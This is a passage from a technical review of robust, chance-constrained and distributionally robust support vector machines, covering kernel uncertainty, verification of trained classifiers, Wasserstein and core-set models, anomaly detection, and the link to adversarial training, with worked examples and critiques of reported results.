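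Jagarlapudi (2010), in *Learning Algorithms Using Chance-Constrained Programs*, extended the approach to nonlinear classifiers and to ordinal regression, which predicts ordered categories such as ratings. (Jagarlapudi appears as Saketha Nath on the 2006 and 2007 papers and as Nath on the 2009 one.) The nonlinear problems have a dual with a single cone constraint, and he wrote fast solvers for this form. The largest speed-up he reports is training 10,000 times faster than the best existing methods, which depends on the specialised solvers as well as on having fewer constraints.

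For future points, as with the MPM, means and variances estimated from small clusters can be inaccurate. Jagarlapudi, Ben-Tal and Bhattacharyya (2013), in *Robust formulations for clustering-based large-scale classification*, therefore required each constraint to hold for all means and variances in a confidence set around the estimates. They derived two confidence sets and showed that the problem is still a second-order cone program for normally distributed clusters with equal variance in every direction. In their experiments, robust classifiers given inaccurate moments were about as accurate as classifiers given the true moments.

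Clustering saves the most work in regions far from the boundary, where the details of individual points hardly matter. Near the boundary, a cluster may need to be split, because its single slack variable does not show whether a few points are badly placed or the whole cluster is on the wrong side. The same trade-off later arose in distributionally robust optimization, where some formulations grow in proportion to the number of data points. *Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) describes several later methods that cluster the data first and build an uncertainty set for each group.

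## Nonlinear classifiers and uncertainty under a kernel, 2001–2025

Nearly every formula so far depends on the score being a linear function of the measurements. A kernel SVM allows a curved boundary instead. It maps each input x to a vector φ(x) in a feature space, which usually has many more dimensions than the input, and trains a linear classifier there. The training algorithm never computes φ(x) itself, because it needs only the products φ(x)·φ(z), and a kernel function k(x, z) gives these directly. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2s²), for example, equals 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s. The weight vector is a combination of the mapped training points, so the score of an input is

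f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ k(xⱼ, x) + b.

A nonlinear kernel distorts a ball around an input when it maps the ball into feature space. With the Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1, so the ball becomes a curved patch on a sphere. The score is a sum of bumps and dips that may have many local minima, and the lowest score over the ball no longer has a simple formula.

Take a positive training point at 0 and a negative one at 2 on a line, with s = 1, coefficients 1 and −1, and b = 0. The score at 0 is 1 − e⁻² = 0.86. If the true input may be anywhere within r = 0.5 of 0, the lowest possible score is 0.56, at x = 0.5. We can find this minimum by inspection, but not with 784 pixels and thousands of training points.

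### Moments, gradients and kernel values

The kernel version of the minimax probability machine (MPM), in the 2001 paper by Lanckriet and colleagues, replaces the input means and covariances in the cone program with those of kernel vectors, and it needs no input ball. The vector kᵢ contains the kernel values between training point i and all the training points. The score of point i is a·kᵢ + b, so the mean and variance of each class's scores come from the mean and covariance of its kernel vectors.

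The bound covers every distribution with the given moments in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, this includes distributions with mass off the sphere, which no input could produce, so the bound is more cautious than necessary. But the bound still depends on correct moments, and a meaningless α of 100% is even easier to obtain than with the linear MPM. If no two training points coincide, the Gaussian kernel matrix is invertible, so some choice of a gives every positive training point one score and every negative point another, even if the labels are random. The ρI term of the robust MPM also prevents this in the kernel case.

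Bi and Zhang again confined each input's uncertainty to a ball, and they approximated the kernel with a first-order Taylor expansion. For fixed coefficients, the score at x + δ is roughly f(x) + δ·∇f(x). The most favourable shift therefore runs the full radius along the gradient, as it ran along w in their linear method.

This approximation can fail when r is not small compared with the kernel width. In the example, the gradient at 0 is −0.27, so maximizing the expansion moves the point to −0.5, with a predicted score of 1.00. The actual score there is 0.84, lower than before the move. The expansion would also be unsafe in a robust constraint, because it overestimates the lowest score in the interval as 0.73 instead of 0.56.

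Shivaswamy and colleagues treated the vector of kernel values as the uncertain quantity. The score is linear in that vector, so if κ̄ and S are its mean and covariance for one training point, the chance constraint has its usual form:

y(a·κ̄ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + γ√(aᵀSa).

The guarantee is again a probability, so it does not cover every point of an input ball.

The moments of the kernel values differ from those of the input. Suppose a measurement has Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.5, and consider its kernel value with a fixed point at the measured position, again with s = 1. The kernel value would be 1 without error, but with error its mean is 0.89 and its standard deviation is 0.13. At η = 0.05, the constraint with the distribution-free γ allows values as low as 0.33, although the kernel value falls below 0.62 only 5% of the time. The ellipsoid extends up to 1.45, although a Gaussian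 kernel never exceeds 1.

### Uncertain kernel matrices

Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Methods for Robust Classification Under Uncertainty in Kernel Matrices*, treat the kernel matrix itself as uncertain. They write it as a combination of given positive semidefinite matrices K₁, K₂, …, with coefficients that may vary within a norm ball. In SVM training, the kernel matrix K determines the squared length of the weight vector, aᵀKa. For fixed a, this squared length is linear in the uncertain coefficients, so its largest increase is again a dual norm, now of the vector (aᵀK₁a, aᵀK₂a, …). If this vector is (0.3, 0.4) and the coefficients vary within a Euclidean ball of radius 1, the largest increase is 0.5.

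The robust problem is a conic quadratic program, which interior-point methods solve slowly when there are many training points. Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues therefore recast it as a saddle-point problem and used a gradient method whose error falls as 1/T² after T steps. In tests on synthetic data and protein structures, the classifiers achieved the intended robustness, and the new algorithm significantly outperformed the interior-point method. Proteins suit this model because a kernel can compare two structures directly, and the limited resolution of the atomic positions makes the kernel values uncertain.

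The protection covers the chosen family of matrices, but a ball around each input does not generally produce such a family. Maggioni and Spinelli (2023), in *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine*, object that the user typically does not know which matrices to combine and may have to find them by sampling. The model is more natural when the kernel values are themselves measured, as in quantum computing, where a device estimates each value from repeated measurements. If the value is estimated as the frequency of an outcome, 100 measurements leave a standard deviation of up to 0.05. *Shot-frugal and Robust quantum kernel classifiers* (2022), with Bhattacharyya among its authors, argues that classifying reliably takes far fewer measurements than estimating the kernel values precisely.

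### Bounds for large data sets

The remaining training methods again model the uncertainty in each input as a ball around it, and look for a ball in feature space that contains that ball's image. In *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers*, Couellan and Jan (2017) replace φ with an explicit map to D features. This avoids storing a kernel value for every pair of training points and lets stochastic gradient methods train the classifier on a few points at a time.

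One of their two maps uses random Fourier features. For a Gaussian kernel, it draws D/2 random vectors ω, whose entries have standard deviation 1/s, and represents x by the pairs cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), scaled by √(2/D). Each pair is a point on a circle. An input error δ turns it through the angle ω·δ, which is at most r‖ω‖. Since 1 − cos θ is at most θ²/2 and never exceeds 2, the whole feature vector moves by at most

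√((4/D) Σⱼ min(2, r²‖ωⱼ‖²/2)).

A robust linear constraint with this radius covers the whole input ball. The guarantee applies to the classifier the user runs, which is built on the approximate features.

The bound is safe but can be far too cautious, because it is computed as if δ could point along every ωⱼ at once. With r = 0.5, s = 1, one measurement and many features, the radius is about 0.50, close to the smallest possible. With 100 measurements, it is 2, the diameter of the sphere that contains all the feature vectors, so the uncertainty set includes every possible input. A wider kernel reduces the problem, but Couellan and Jan acknowledge that it may separate the classes less well. For equal errors in n measurements, their condition for keeping the angles below θ with high probability is s ≥ 3r√n/θ.

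Couellan and Jan's other map, the Nyström method, builds features from the kernel values between x and a chosen subset of training points. Their bound for it is also safe, but it is larger than necessary because they bound each feature's change by the length of the whole vector of changes in the kernel values, then add up the squares. The features come from orthonormal directions, so the sum of the squared changes cannot exceed that length squared. With 100 features, using this tighter limit makes the radius ten times smaller. They report no experiments with either map.

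### The model of Maggioni and Spinelli

Maggioni and Spinelli work with the exact kernel. The squared distance between two mapped inputs is

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² = k(x′, x′) − 2k(x′, x) + k(x, x).

For the Gaussian kernel, the first and last terms are 1 and the middle one depends only on the distance between the inputs. The distance in feature space grows with the distance between the inputs, so a Euclidean ball of radius r around x maps into a ball around φ(x) of radius

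R = √(2 − 2exp(−r²/2s²)).

With r = 0.5 and s = 1, the exponential is 0.8825 and the radius is R = √0.235 ≈ 0.48. For small r, the radius is about r/s, and it never exceeds √2, however large the input error.

For the polynomial kernel (x·z)ᵈ, the radius is

R = (‖x‖ + r)ᵈ − ‖x‖ᵈ.

If the kernel is (x·z + c)ᵈ, R² is the sum, for k from 0 to d − 1, of

(d choose k) cᵏ [(‖x‖ + r)ᵈ⁻ᵏ − ‖x‖ᵈ⁻ᵏ]².

With d = 2, c = 1 and r = 0.5, R is 1.44 for a point at distance 1 from the origin and 2.36 at distance 2. The same measurement error therefore gives a larger R for points farther from the origin, so shifting the data changes the amount of protection.

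Maggioni and Spinelli also allow other norms. A box of half-width r in n dimensions fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius r√n, so r√n replaces r in the formulas. A 1-norm ball of radius r fits inside a Euclidean ball of the same radius, so r stays unchanged.

In the version they tested, the training problem is

minimize Σⱼ|aⱼ| + C Σξᵢ subject to

yᵢ(Σⱼ aⱼKᵢⱼ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + Rᵢ Σⱼ |aⱼ|√Kⱼⱼ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

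This is a linear program. A second step keeps the coefficients and searches for the offset b that leaves the fewest training points on the wrong side, after subtracting the same error term from their scores.

Their theorem calls this problem equivalent to requiring the margin at every point of the input set. The proof, however, shows only that the score cannot change by more than the last term. The constraint is therefore safe but too cautious, as the example with points at 0 and 2 illustrates:

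| How the lowest score within 0.5 of the positive point is found | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.56 |
| First-order expansion | 0.73 |
| Exact minimum over the feature-space ball | 0.23 |
| Maggioni and Spinelli's constraint | −0.10 |

The classifier labels the whole interval correctly, but the constraint treats part of it as misclassified. Some of this conservatism comes from the feature-space ball, which contains many points that are not images of any input. The rest comes from bounding the error's effect on each training point's term separately and adding the bounds, as if one error could be the worst for every term. Using R√(aᵀKa) for the last term would remove this second source of conservatism and keep the problem convex, but it would require solving a cone program.

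### Results on twelve data sets

Maggioni and Spinelli averaged test errors over 96 random splits, each using 75% of the data for training. The table gives these errors in per cent, where "ordinary" means the same model without uncertainty.

| Data set | Kernel | Ordinary | Diamond | Ball | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | Gaussian | 20.47 | 19.12 | 19.30 | 19.61 |
| Parkinson | Linear | 13.19 | 12.98 | 12.37 | 12.61 |
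| Heart disease | Linear | 17.48 | 16.84 | 17.53 | 16.36 |
| Dermatology | Quadratic | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Climate model crashes | Linear | 5.01 | 4.47 | 4.50 | 4.34 |
| Breast cancer diagnostic | Quadratic | 3.02 | 2.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| Breast cancer | Linear | 3.17 | 2.97 | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| Blood transfusion | Cubic | 20.72 | 20.60 | 20.55 | 20.64 |
| Mammographic mass | Quadratic | 15.71 | 15.49 | 15.42 | 15.54 |
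| Biodegradation | Gaussian | 12.88 | 11.78 | 12.72 | 12.86 |
| Iris | Gaussian | 3.10 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 2.87 |
| Wine | Linear | 2.77 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.51 |

The robust versions had lower errors in 33 of 36 comparisons, but most gains are small and the selection of settings favours the robust versions. Maggioni and Spinelli chose the kernel and data scaling by test error, then tried seven sizes for each uncertainty set, and the table apparently shows the best. Five of the twelve selected kernels are linear, so those rows provide little evidence about nonlinear robustness.

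The best robust result had a lower error than a standard SVM from the scikit-learn library on eight of ten data sets, but a higher error on Parkinson (12.37% against 9.41%) and dermatology (0.55% against 0.11%). The difference from the linear robust classifier of Faccini and colleagues was not statistically significant.

Maggioni and Spinelli did not perturb the test points, so the errors measure ordinary accuracy. However, one result suggests that the model tolerates little perturbation. On the breast cancer diagnostic data, it misclassified every malignant case once r exceeded a thousandth of the largest standard deviation of any measurement in the class. Real measurement errors could easily be larger. The cautious penalty probably caused this failure, since linear classifiers separate these classes well.

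### Checking a trained classifier

A user can also train a kernel SVM by any method and then check whether its prediction could change within a given set around a new input. Ranzato and Zanella (2019) do this in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* with a program, SAVer. SAVer computes an interval guaranteed to contain the score of every input in the set. If the whole interval is on one side of zero, no perturbation in the set can change the label. If the interval includes zero, the result for a nonlinear kernel is inconclusive, because the interval may be wider than the true range of scores.

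The simplest technique is interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper limits through each step of the calculation. In the example with points at 0 and 2, it gives the exact minimum of 0.56, because x = 0.5 is the worst position for both kernel values. Usually, the terms have different worst positions, and interval arithmetic combines them as if they could occur together. For the same reason, it gives x − x a range from −2 to 2 when x lies between −1 and 1.

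SAVer also uses reduced affine forms, which record how each quantity depends on each input measurement and collect the errors from nonlinear steps in one extra term. In Ranzato and Zanella's two-dimensional example with a quadratic kernel, interval arithmetic bounds the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which includes both signs and so cannot rule out a label change. The affine form bounds it between 0.20 and 3.07, so the label cannot change. Neither technique is always better, so SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap of their intervals.

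For a linear two-class classifier and a box-shaped perturbation region, the interval is exact, and SAVer can also produce a perturbation that changes the label whenever one exists. With more classes, SAVer must combine several two-class decisions, and the overall result may be undecided even when each decision is exact.

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and compared it with DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks. They used the first 100 test images and let every pixel change by up to r. The table shows the percentage of images for which each program proved that the label could not change. The network figures are readings from published charts.

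| r | SVM, Gaussian kernel | SVM, degree-9 polynomial | Network with adversarial training | Network with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 98.9 | 98 | 95 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 97.8 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 96.7 | 80 | 10 |

These percentages depend on the verifier as well as the classifier. DeepPoly certified 10% of the images for the standard network, but some of the 90% it could not certify may also be robust. The SVM results are still strong evidence of robustness on these images, because every certificate covers the full box of perturbations. However, an r of 0.03 is small, about eight of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image.

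Verification took at most half a second per image on average, and longer for classifiers with more support vectors (the training points with nonzero coefficients). Training on more images reduced the share of images that SAVer could certify, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. SAVer could also certify fewer images of clothing than of digits, especially when the perturbation could replace the image's border, which is mostly empty in the digit images.

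*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) obtains its bounds from optimization duality. Any feasible dual solution gives a lower bound on the scores in the set. A positive bound therefore certifies a positive prediction throughout the set, even if the solver stops before finding the best bound.

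## Distributionally robust chance constraints, 2018–2026

Recent work on chance-constrained SVMs has mostly kept the constraint and changed the ambiguity set, the family of distributions for which the constraint must hold.

*Distributionally robust joint chance constraints* explains why relying on a single estimated distribution is risky. Errors in the estimate can lead to over-optimistic solutions that often violate the constraint under the true distribution.

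The 2006 model of Shivaswamy and colleagues already used the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, both assumed to be known exactly. Later models allowed for errors in these moments, combined the training points in one chance constraint, or defined the set by distance from the distribution of the observed data instead of by moments.

### Errors in the moments

Pardalos (2016), in *Robust Machine Learning Optimization Models with Data Uncertainties*, wrote the known-moment constraint as a semidefinite program and proved that it reduces to the 2006 cone constraint. In the semidefinite program, the solver searches for a quadratic function of x that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the point misses its margin. Its average is an upper bound on the probability of a miss, so the constraint requires the average to be at most η. The proof of the MPM's bound used the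 same kind of function, but here the solver finds it.

The semidefinite form is much larger than the cone constraint. With 30 measurements, it needs a symmetric 31 × 31 matrix of unknowns, with 496 distinct entries, for each training point, while the cone constraint needs no such matrix. But the semidefinite form can include further conditions on the distributions, for which the cone formula may not hold.

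Suppose the true mean lies within Mahalanobis distance ν of the estimate x̄⁰, and the true covariance within Frobenius distance ρ of Σ⁰. The argument for the robust MPM, applied to a single training point, gives

y(w·x̄⁰ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + (γ + ν)√(wᵀ(Σ⁰ + ρI)w).

This is still a cone constraint. At η = 0.05, setting ν = 0.5 raises the distribution-free scale by 11%, from 4.36 to 4.86, and would raise the Gaussian scale of 1.64 by 30%.

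Moments are difficult to estimate for a single training point. If a laboratory measures 30 quantities ten times on the same sample, a typical ν is √(30/10), or 1.7, and the estimated covariance is zero in most directions. Many studies have only one measurement per sample, so the user has to assume a covariance.

*Tight Bound for Sum of Heterogeneous Random Variables* (2022) assumes the errors are independent and compares its SVM constraint with the Chebyshev one. Like the Bernstein constraint's guarantee, its guarantee depends on that independence.

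Each of these models has one cone constraint per training point. Fan, Pardalos and Wang (2017) considered interior-point solvers too inefficient for large data sets and used stochastic subgradient descent instead, which adjusts w using a few points at a time.

### All the points together

With 20 training points and η = 0.05, each point may miss its requirement up to 5% of the time. The union bound limits the probability of at least one miss to the sum of the separate probabilities, which here is 20 × 5% = 100%, so it doesn't guarantee that all the points will ever meet their requirements at once. There can be a miss every time if the errors are dependent in such a way that exactly one point misses each time.

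A joint chance constraint instead requires

Prob{ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every i } ≥ 1 − η.

The simplest way to enforce a joint chance constraint is to divide the allowed risk among the points. *Optimized Bonferroni Approximations of Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints* describes this use of the union bound as a conservative approximation. If a total risk of 0.05 is divided equally among 20 points, each gets a violation level of 0.0025, and the distribution-free γ rises from 4.36 to 20.0. If the points are independent, γ is only slightly lower, at 19.7. The Gaussian γ rises much less, from 1.64 to 2.81.

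An equal division gives points far from the boundary more risk than they need. Suppose 18 of the 20 points clear their requirement by 40 standard deviations. By the Chebyshev bound, their combined risk is at most 1.1%, out of the 5% allowed for all 20. The other two can then have 1.9% each, which needs a γ of only 7.1.

*Distributionally robust chance-constrained kernel-based support vector machine* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Khanjani-Shiraz and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality to obtain a second-order cone program for the joint SVM. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) reviews Nemirovski and Shapiro's version of the Bernstein method, which also extends to joint constraints.

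Like the separate guarantees, the joint guarantee covers only the training points. It is useful if those samples must stay correctly classified when someone measures them again. For new patients or images, the large γ may even make the classifier worse, as oversized uncertainty sets do.

Peng, Canessa and Allen-Zhao (2021) instead use a joint constraint for problems with several classes, requiring a case from one class to score correctly against all rival classes at once with at least a stated probability. They approximate this probability by the share of the class's training points that meet this requirement, and use binary variables to choose which points to ignore.

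Ignoring some points can help with mislabelled examples, which the earlier models did not address. In a soft-margin SVM, a mislabelled point's slack grows the farther the point lies on the wrong side, whereas an ignored point has no effect. However, the method treats the training sample as the true distribution, so it has no ambiguity set to protect against an unrepresentative sample.

### Moving probability mass

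The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance ε of the observed one. With ε = 0.1, all the mass may move by 0.1, or 5% of it may move by 2 while the rest stays where it is.

For a training point measured once, the observed distribution has all its mass at x. To make the point fail with probability η, an η share of the mass must cross the distance to the failing region, and the budget allows it to travel ε/η. The chance constraint is therefore

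y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + (ε/η)‖w‖.

This is the robust constraint for a ball of radius r = ε/η, which is 2 in the example. If the budget limits the average squared distance to ε², the radius is ε/√η, or 0.45. In both cases, using the same ε for every point gives balls of equal radius, and therefore the same family of classifiers as the ordinary SVM.

A single constraint for a whole class, by contrast, depends on the points nearest to failure. Let dᵢ be the distance from training point i to the region where it would fail, with dᵢ = 0 if the point is already inside. For N points, with ηN a whole number, the constraint holds exactly when the ηN smallest distances sum to at least εN. With 100 points, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the five points nearest to failure must be at least 2 away on average.

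Which points these are depends on w, so they cannot be identified before the problem is solved, which makes the problem combinatorial. Ma and Wang (2021), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained svm model with ℓ₂-Wasserstein distance*, turn their model into a program with 0–1 variables, which can take very long to solve when it has many such variables.

A common alternative limits the average of the worst η share of outcomes, which is more cautious than limiting how often the constraint is violated. Gu and Wang (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Programming with Wasserstein Metric*, apply it to joint constraints. The resulting approximation is still not convex, but it is convex in each of two groups of variables when the other is fixed. They also derive a further relaxation that is convex.

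Other Wasserstein SVMs have no chance constraint. *A Distributionally-robust Approach for Finding Support Vector Machines* (2015) minimizes the largest expected hinge loss over the ball, plus a regularization term. Moving an input by one unit raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖*, so the worst expected loss is at most

average slack + ε‖w‖*.

If inputs may move anywhere and labels stay fixed, the worst case comes arbitrarily close to this limit. With Euclidean distances, the result is again an ordinary SVM with a different penalty. The 2015 paper reports that its method had a higher area under the ROC curve than the SVM on several test problems. Under these conditions, these gains would have to come from how the penalty was chosen for each method. A set that also restricted where inputs could lie might produce new classifiers.

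### Core sets

In *Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets*, Li, Bao and Xing (2025) replace the constraints on individual points with one chance constraint for each of the two classes, however many training points there are. Their ambiguity set allows for errors in the class mean and covariance, as the robust MPM does.

With only those conditions, the model is close to the 2007 classifier with specified error rates, and it is very conservative. In the first example of Li and colleagues, two Gaussian classes have unit variances and means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), 2.83 apart. At η = 0.05, the hyperplane would have to be at least 4.36 standard deviations from each mean, so the means would have to be at least 8.72 apart even if the moments were known exactly. Any nonzero w then adds more slack than it removes, and Li and colleagues obtained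 a w of approximately zero.

They therefore added a condition on where most of the probability lies. A core set is an ellipsoid that contains the estimated class mean. Its centre can be some way along the line towards the other class, because the points nearest the boundary matter most to an SVM. The condition is

average distance from x to the core set ≤ 1/θ,

where the user chooses θ. The distribution may extend outside the core set, but by Markov's inequality the probability of being more than d away is at most 1/(θd). Protection is therefore strong near the core set and weakens with distance, since the ambiguity set allows only a little probability far away.

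In the example, θ is 400, so the average distance from the core set is at most 0.0025, and no more than 5% of the probability can lie more than 0.05 from it. A hyperplane whose margin clears the core set by 0.05 therefore satisfies the chance constraint. In effect, the classifier separates two ellipsoids with a small allowance around them.

This makes the problem solvable, but the 5% no longer limits the error on the true classes. When the core set is centred on the class mean, it contains about 10% of the training points. The average distance from a random point of the true Gaussian class to that core set is about 0.8, more than 300 times the distance limit, so the ambiguity set excludes the distribution that produced the data. No classifier could have met the 5% limit for both true classes, because every classifier has an error of at least 7.9% on one of them.

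The core sets are better understood as a way to train the classifier. Li and colleagues found that moving the sets towards the boundary increased accuracy, and that enlarging one pushed the hyperplane towards the other class. The position and size of the sets affect where the boundary lies, and a user can choose both by cross-validation.

The constraint has an exact semidefinite form when each class has one core set, as in all the tests. When a class has several, the proof uses the same multiplier for all of them, although each could have its own. The resulting constraint is still safe, but it may be more conservative than necessary.

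### Tests of the globalized model

Li and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary SVM and with two models that have a chance constraint for each training point. One of these takes each point's mean as exact, and the other allows for error in it. In both, they set each point's covariance to a hundredth of its class's covariance instead of estimating it from repeated measurements, so the assumed measurement error was a tenth of the class's spread.

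They trained on 20% of each real data set, tested on the rest, and averaged over 20 random splits. The table gives accuracies in per cent and running times in seconds. The per-point column is for the model with exact means.

| Data set | Test points | SVM | Per-point model | Globalized | SVM time | Globalized time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 546 | 94.24 | 95.40 | 95.79 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
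| Balance-scale | 461 | 94.78 | 95.10 | 95.15 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Ionosphere | 281 | 83.20 | 82.33 | 84.96 | 0.74 | 8.04 |
| Mushrooms | 6,499 | 99.93 | not run | 99.88 (approximate) | 26.42 | 39.87 |
| Cod-RNA | 47,628 | 92.90 | not run | 93.46 | 23.92 | 0.93 |

The globalized model had the highest accuracy on four of the five data sets, and its results usually varied less between splits. But the gains over the SVM were all below two percentage points, and tuning the SVM might have eliminated them. Li and colleagues adjusted the position and size of the core sets for each data set but used the penalty C = 16 for every model, which left the SVM with no tuned setting.

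The simulated tests have a similar weakness. Both classes were Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so with exact covariances the per-point models would put a ball of the same size around every point and be equivalent to an SVM with a different C. As expected, the per-point models were about as accurate as the SVM.

In 30 dimensions with 60 training points per class, the globalized model reached 98.43% accuracy, compared with 97.82% for the SVM. The best possible accuracy is 99.3%. Assigning each test point to the class with the nearer estimated mean should achieve about 99.2% on these data. The simulation therefore favours methods built on class means and is weak evidence for core sets in particular.

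Allowing for error in the mean made almost no difference to accuracy. In the 30-dimensional test, it raised the scale of each point's ellipsoid from 4.36 to about 5.15, and accuracy changed from 97.60% to 97.63%.

The time savings are clearer. When the training set grew from 120 to 480 points, the time taken by the per-point models rose from about 3.4 to 17 seconds, while the globalized model took between 4 and 6 seconds throughout. On Cod-RNA, with nearly 12,000 training points and eight measurements per point, the globalized model was about 25 times as fast as LIBSVM, a standard SVM package.

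The number of measurements is a greater obstacle. Going from 10 to 50 measurements raised the globalized model's time from 1 to 32 seconds. Li and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that keeps the full class means but accounts for spread only in the directions where each class varies most, so it gives less protection. In a test with 50 measurements, keeping five directions reduced the time from 34.5 seconds to 1 second and left accuracy at 98.6%. Their theoretical limit on the approximation error was 12.3, while the actual error was 0.025, and they acknowledge that the limit is a poor estimate.

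Faccini and colleagues tested linear classifiers on real data, using either robust constraints or distributionally robust constraints based on moments. The robust classifiers helped most on data sets with few observations, while the distributionally robust ones could achieve higher accuracy on larger data sets. The small-sample result resembles the one for robust Fisher discriminant analysis, and extra regularization could also explain it.

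### Curved boundaries

A curved boundary again requires the mean and covariance of each uncertain point in feature space. Lin and colleagues estimate them by drawing several samples from each training point's error distribution and mapping the samples with the kernel. The chance constraint then becomes the usual cone constraint on the kernel coefficients.

They also prove a version that corrects for a limited number of samples. They leave the correction out of their computations because it depends on the maximum length of the mapped inputs, which they consider hard to calculate. For the Gaussian kernel, however, that length is always 1. With 50 samples per point, η = 0.2 and 95% confidence, the correction alone adds about 2.03‖w‖ to the required margin. No two mapped inputs are more than 2 apart, so the optimal solution is w = 0. Even in the most favourable case, a useful classifier would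 need more than 850 samples per point.

In their first experiment, Lin and colleagues trained on 20 points in two dimensions and tested on new noisy versions of the same points, which measures resistance to measurement error rather than accuracy on new cases. Setting η = 1 gives an ordinary SVM trained on the means. With a Gaussian kernel and normal noise, accuracy rose from 96.7% at η = 1 to 98.0% at η = 0.1. With heavier-tailed noise from a t-distribution, it rose from 92.6% to 93.7% at η = 0.2 but fell to 91.7% at η = 0.1. The standard deviations were around 5 percentage points over 100 repetitions, so differences of about one point are uncertain.

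The samples make the problem large. With 100 training points and 50 samples for each, a commercial interior-point solver took 10,215 seconds, or nearly three hours. Lin and colleagues' algorithm, which alternates between small subproblems with explicit solutions, took 94 seconds. With a quadratic kernel, its accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 98.0% for the interior-point solver.

They also compared the two solvers on sonar, ionosphere and breast cancer data, but measured accuracy on the training points. Separately, they report that their model outperformed some commonly used kernel SVMs on public data sets that had no information about measurement error. In those tests, they grouped the training data into at most eight clusters and used each cluster's moments, much as the 2006 clustering method did. Any gain there therefore comes from summarizing the training data differently.

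In *A distributionally robust chance-constrained kernel-free quadratic surface support vector machine*, Lin, Fang and colleagues (2024) fit a quadratic boundary directly to the measurements instead of mapping them to a feature space, so the known means and covariances apply unchanged. The model again has semidefinite and second-order cone forms.

### Detecting anomalies

Factories and banks often have many examples of normal activity but very few of faults or fraud. A one-class SVM learns from normal data alone. It finds the hyperplane in feature space that is farthest from the origin while still separating most of the data from the origin, and treats points on the origin's side as anomalies. With a Gaussian kernel, such a hyperplane always exists because all kernel values are positive.

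Noormohammadi, MirHassani and Hooshmand Khaligh (2023), in *Anomaly Detection Under Uncertainty Using Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach*, give each training point a chance constraint with known moments:

w·μ ≥ b − ξ + γ√(wᵀΣw).

Here μ and Σ are the point's mean and covariance in feature space, and b is the score below which the classifier reports an anomaly. The constraint keeps the boundary outside an ellipsoid around each normal point, which should reduce false alarms when the measurements are noisy.

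Noormohammadi and colleagues used three simulated data sets, with 100 normal points and two anomalies for training. Each test set had 35 normal points and five anomalies. Their classifier labelled all 40 test points correctly in all three random splits of each data set. The ordinary one-class SVM's accuracy ranged from 70% to 100%.

The difference was larger on data with added noise. In one split of the first data set, with normally distributed noise, the robust classifier had an F1 score for anomalies of 91% and the ordinary one 20%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught.) The published scores imply that about 2% of the noisy points were anomalies, the same share as in the training set, so these points appear to be training points with noise added. At that share, a classifier that catches every anomaly has an F1 score of 20% if it also flags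 about 16% of the normal points. A lower alarm threshold would also reduce false alarms, but Noormohammadi and colleagues did not test the ordinary method with a threshold adjusted for the noise.

In that example, they set η to 0.01, which gives γ = 9.95, and drew five samples per training point to estimate its moments in feature space. Five samples cannot support a 99% guarantee for every distribution with the true moments. The large γ may still have worked well as a setting because the simulated anomalies were far enough away to leave room for a wide normal region.

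## How these perturbation models compare with norm-bounded adversarial perturbations

The models so far mostly treat errors in the input as accidents of measurement, but a fraudster or spammer chooses them on purpose. In 2013 and 2014, researchers in computer security and neural networks began to measure how far someone must change an input before a trained classifier gets it wrong. A norm-bounded adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input, chosen to make the classifier misclassify it, whose norm is at most r.

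*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) studies an attacker who starts from a malicious file and lowers its score as far as possible while staying within a fixed distance of the original. Earlier work on evasion covered linear classifiers and a few others. Its method follows the gradient of the score, so it also works on kernel SVMs and neural networks.

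Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean norm, that makes a deep network assign it to a chosen wrong class. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they found misclassified images close to correctly classified ones, although random sampling in the same neighbourhood rarely found them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the networks' nearly linear behaviour causes these errors, and began their analysis with a linear classifier.

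### The same constraint for a linear classifier

Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has already altered. For a linear classifier with the SVM's hinge loss, the worst loss within norm r of a training point is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of max(0, 1 − y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + r‖w‖*).

If we call this loss ξ, it is the smallest nonnegative number that satisfies

y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + r‖w‖*.

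This is the robust SVM constraint, so adversarial training of a linear SVM is the robust SVM with a set of the same size around every training point. The sets are balls if the attack is limited in the Euclidean norm and cubes if it is limited in the maximum norm, which lets every measurement change by up to r. For cubes, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. El Ghaoui used that penalty for cubes in 2002, and Goodfellow and colleagues obtained it in 2014 with the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss.

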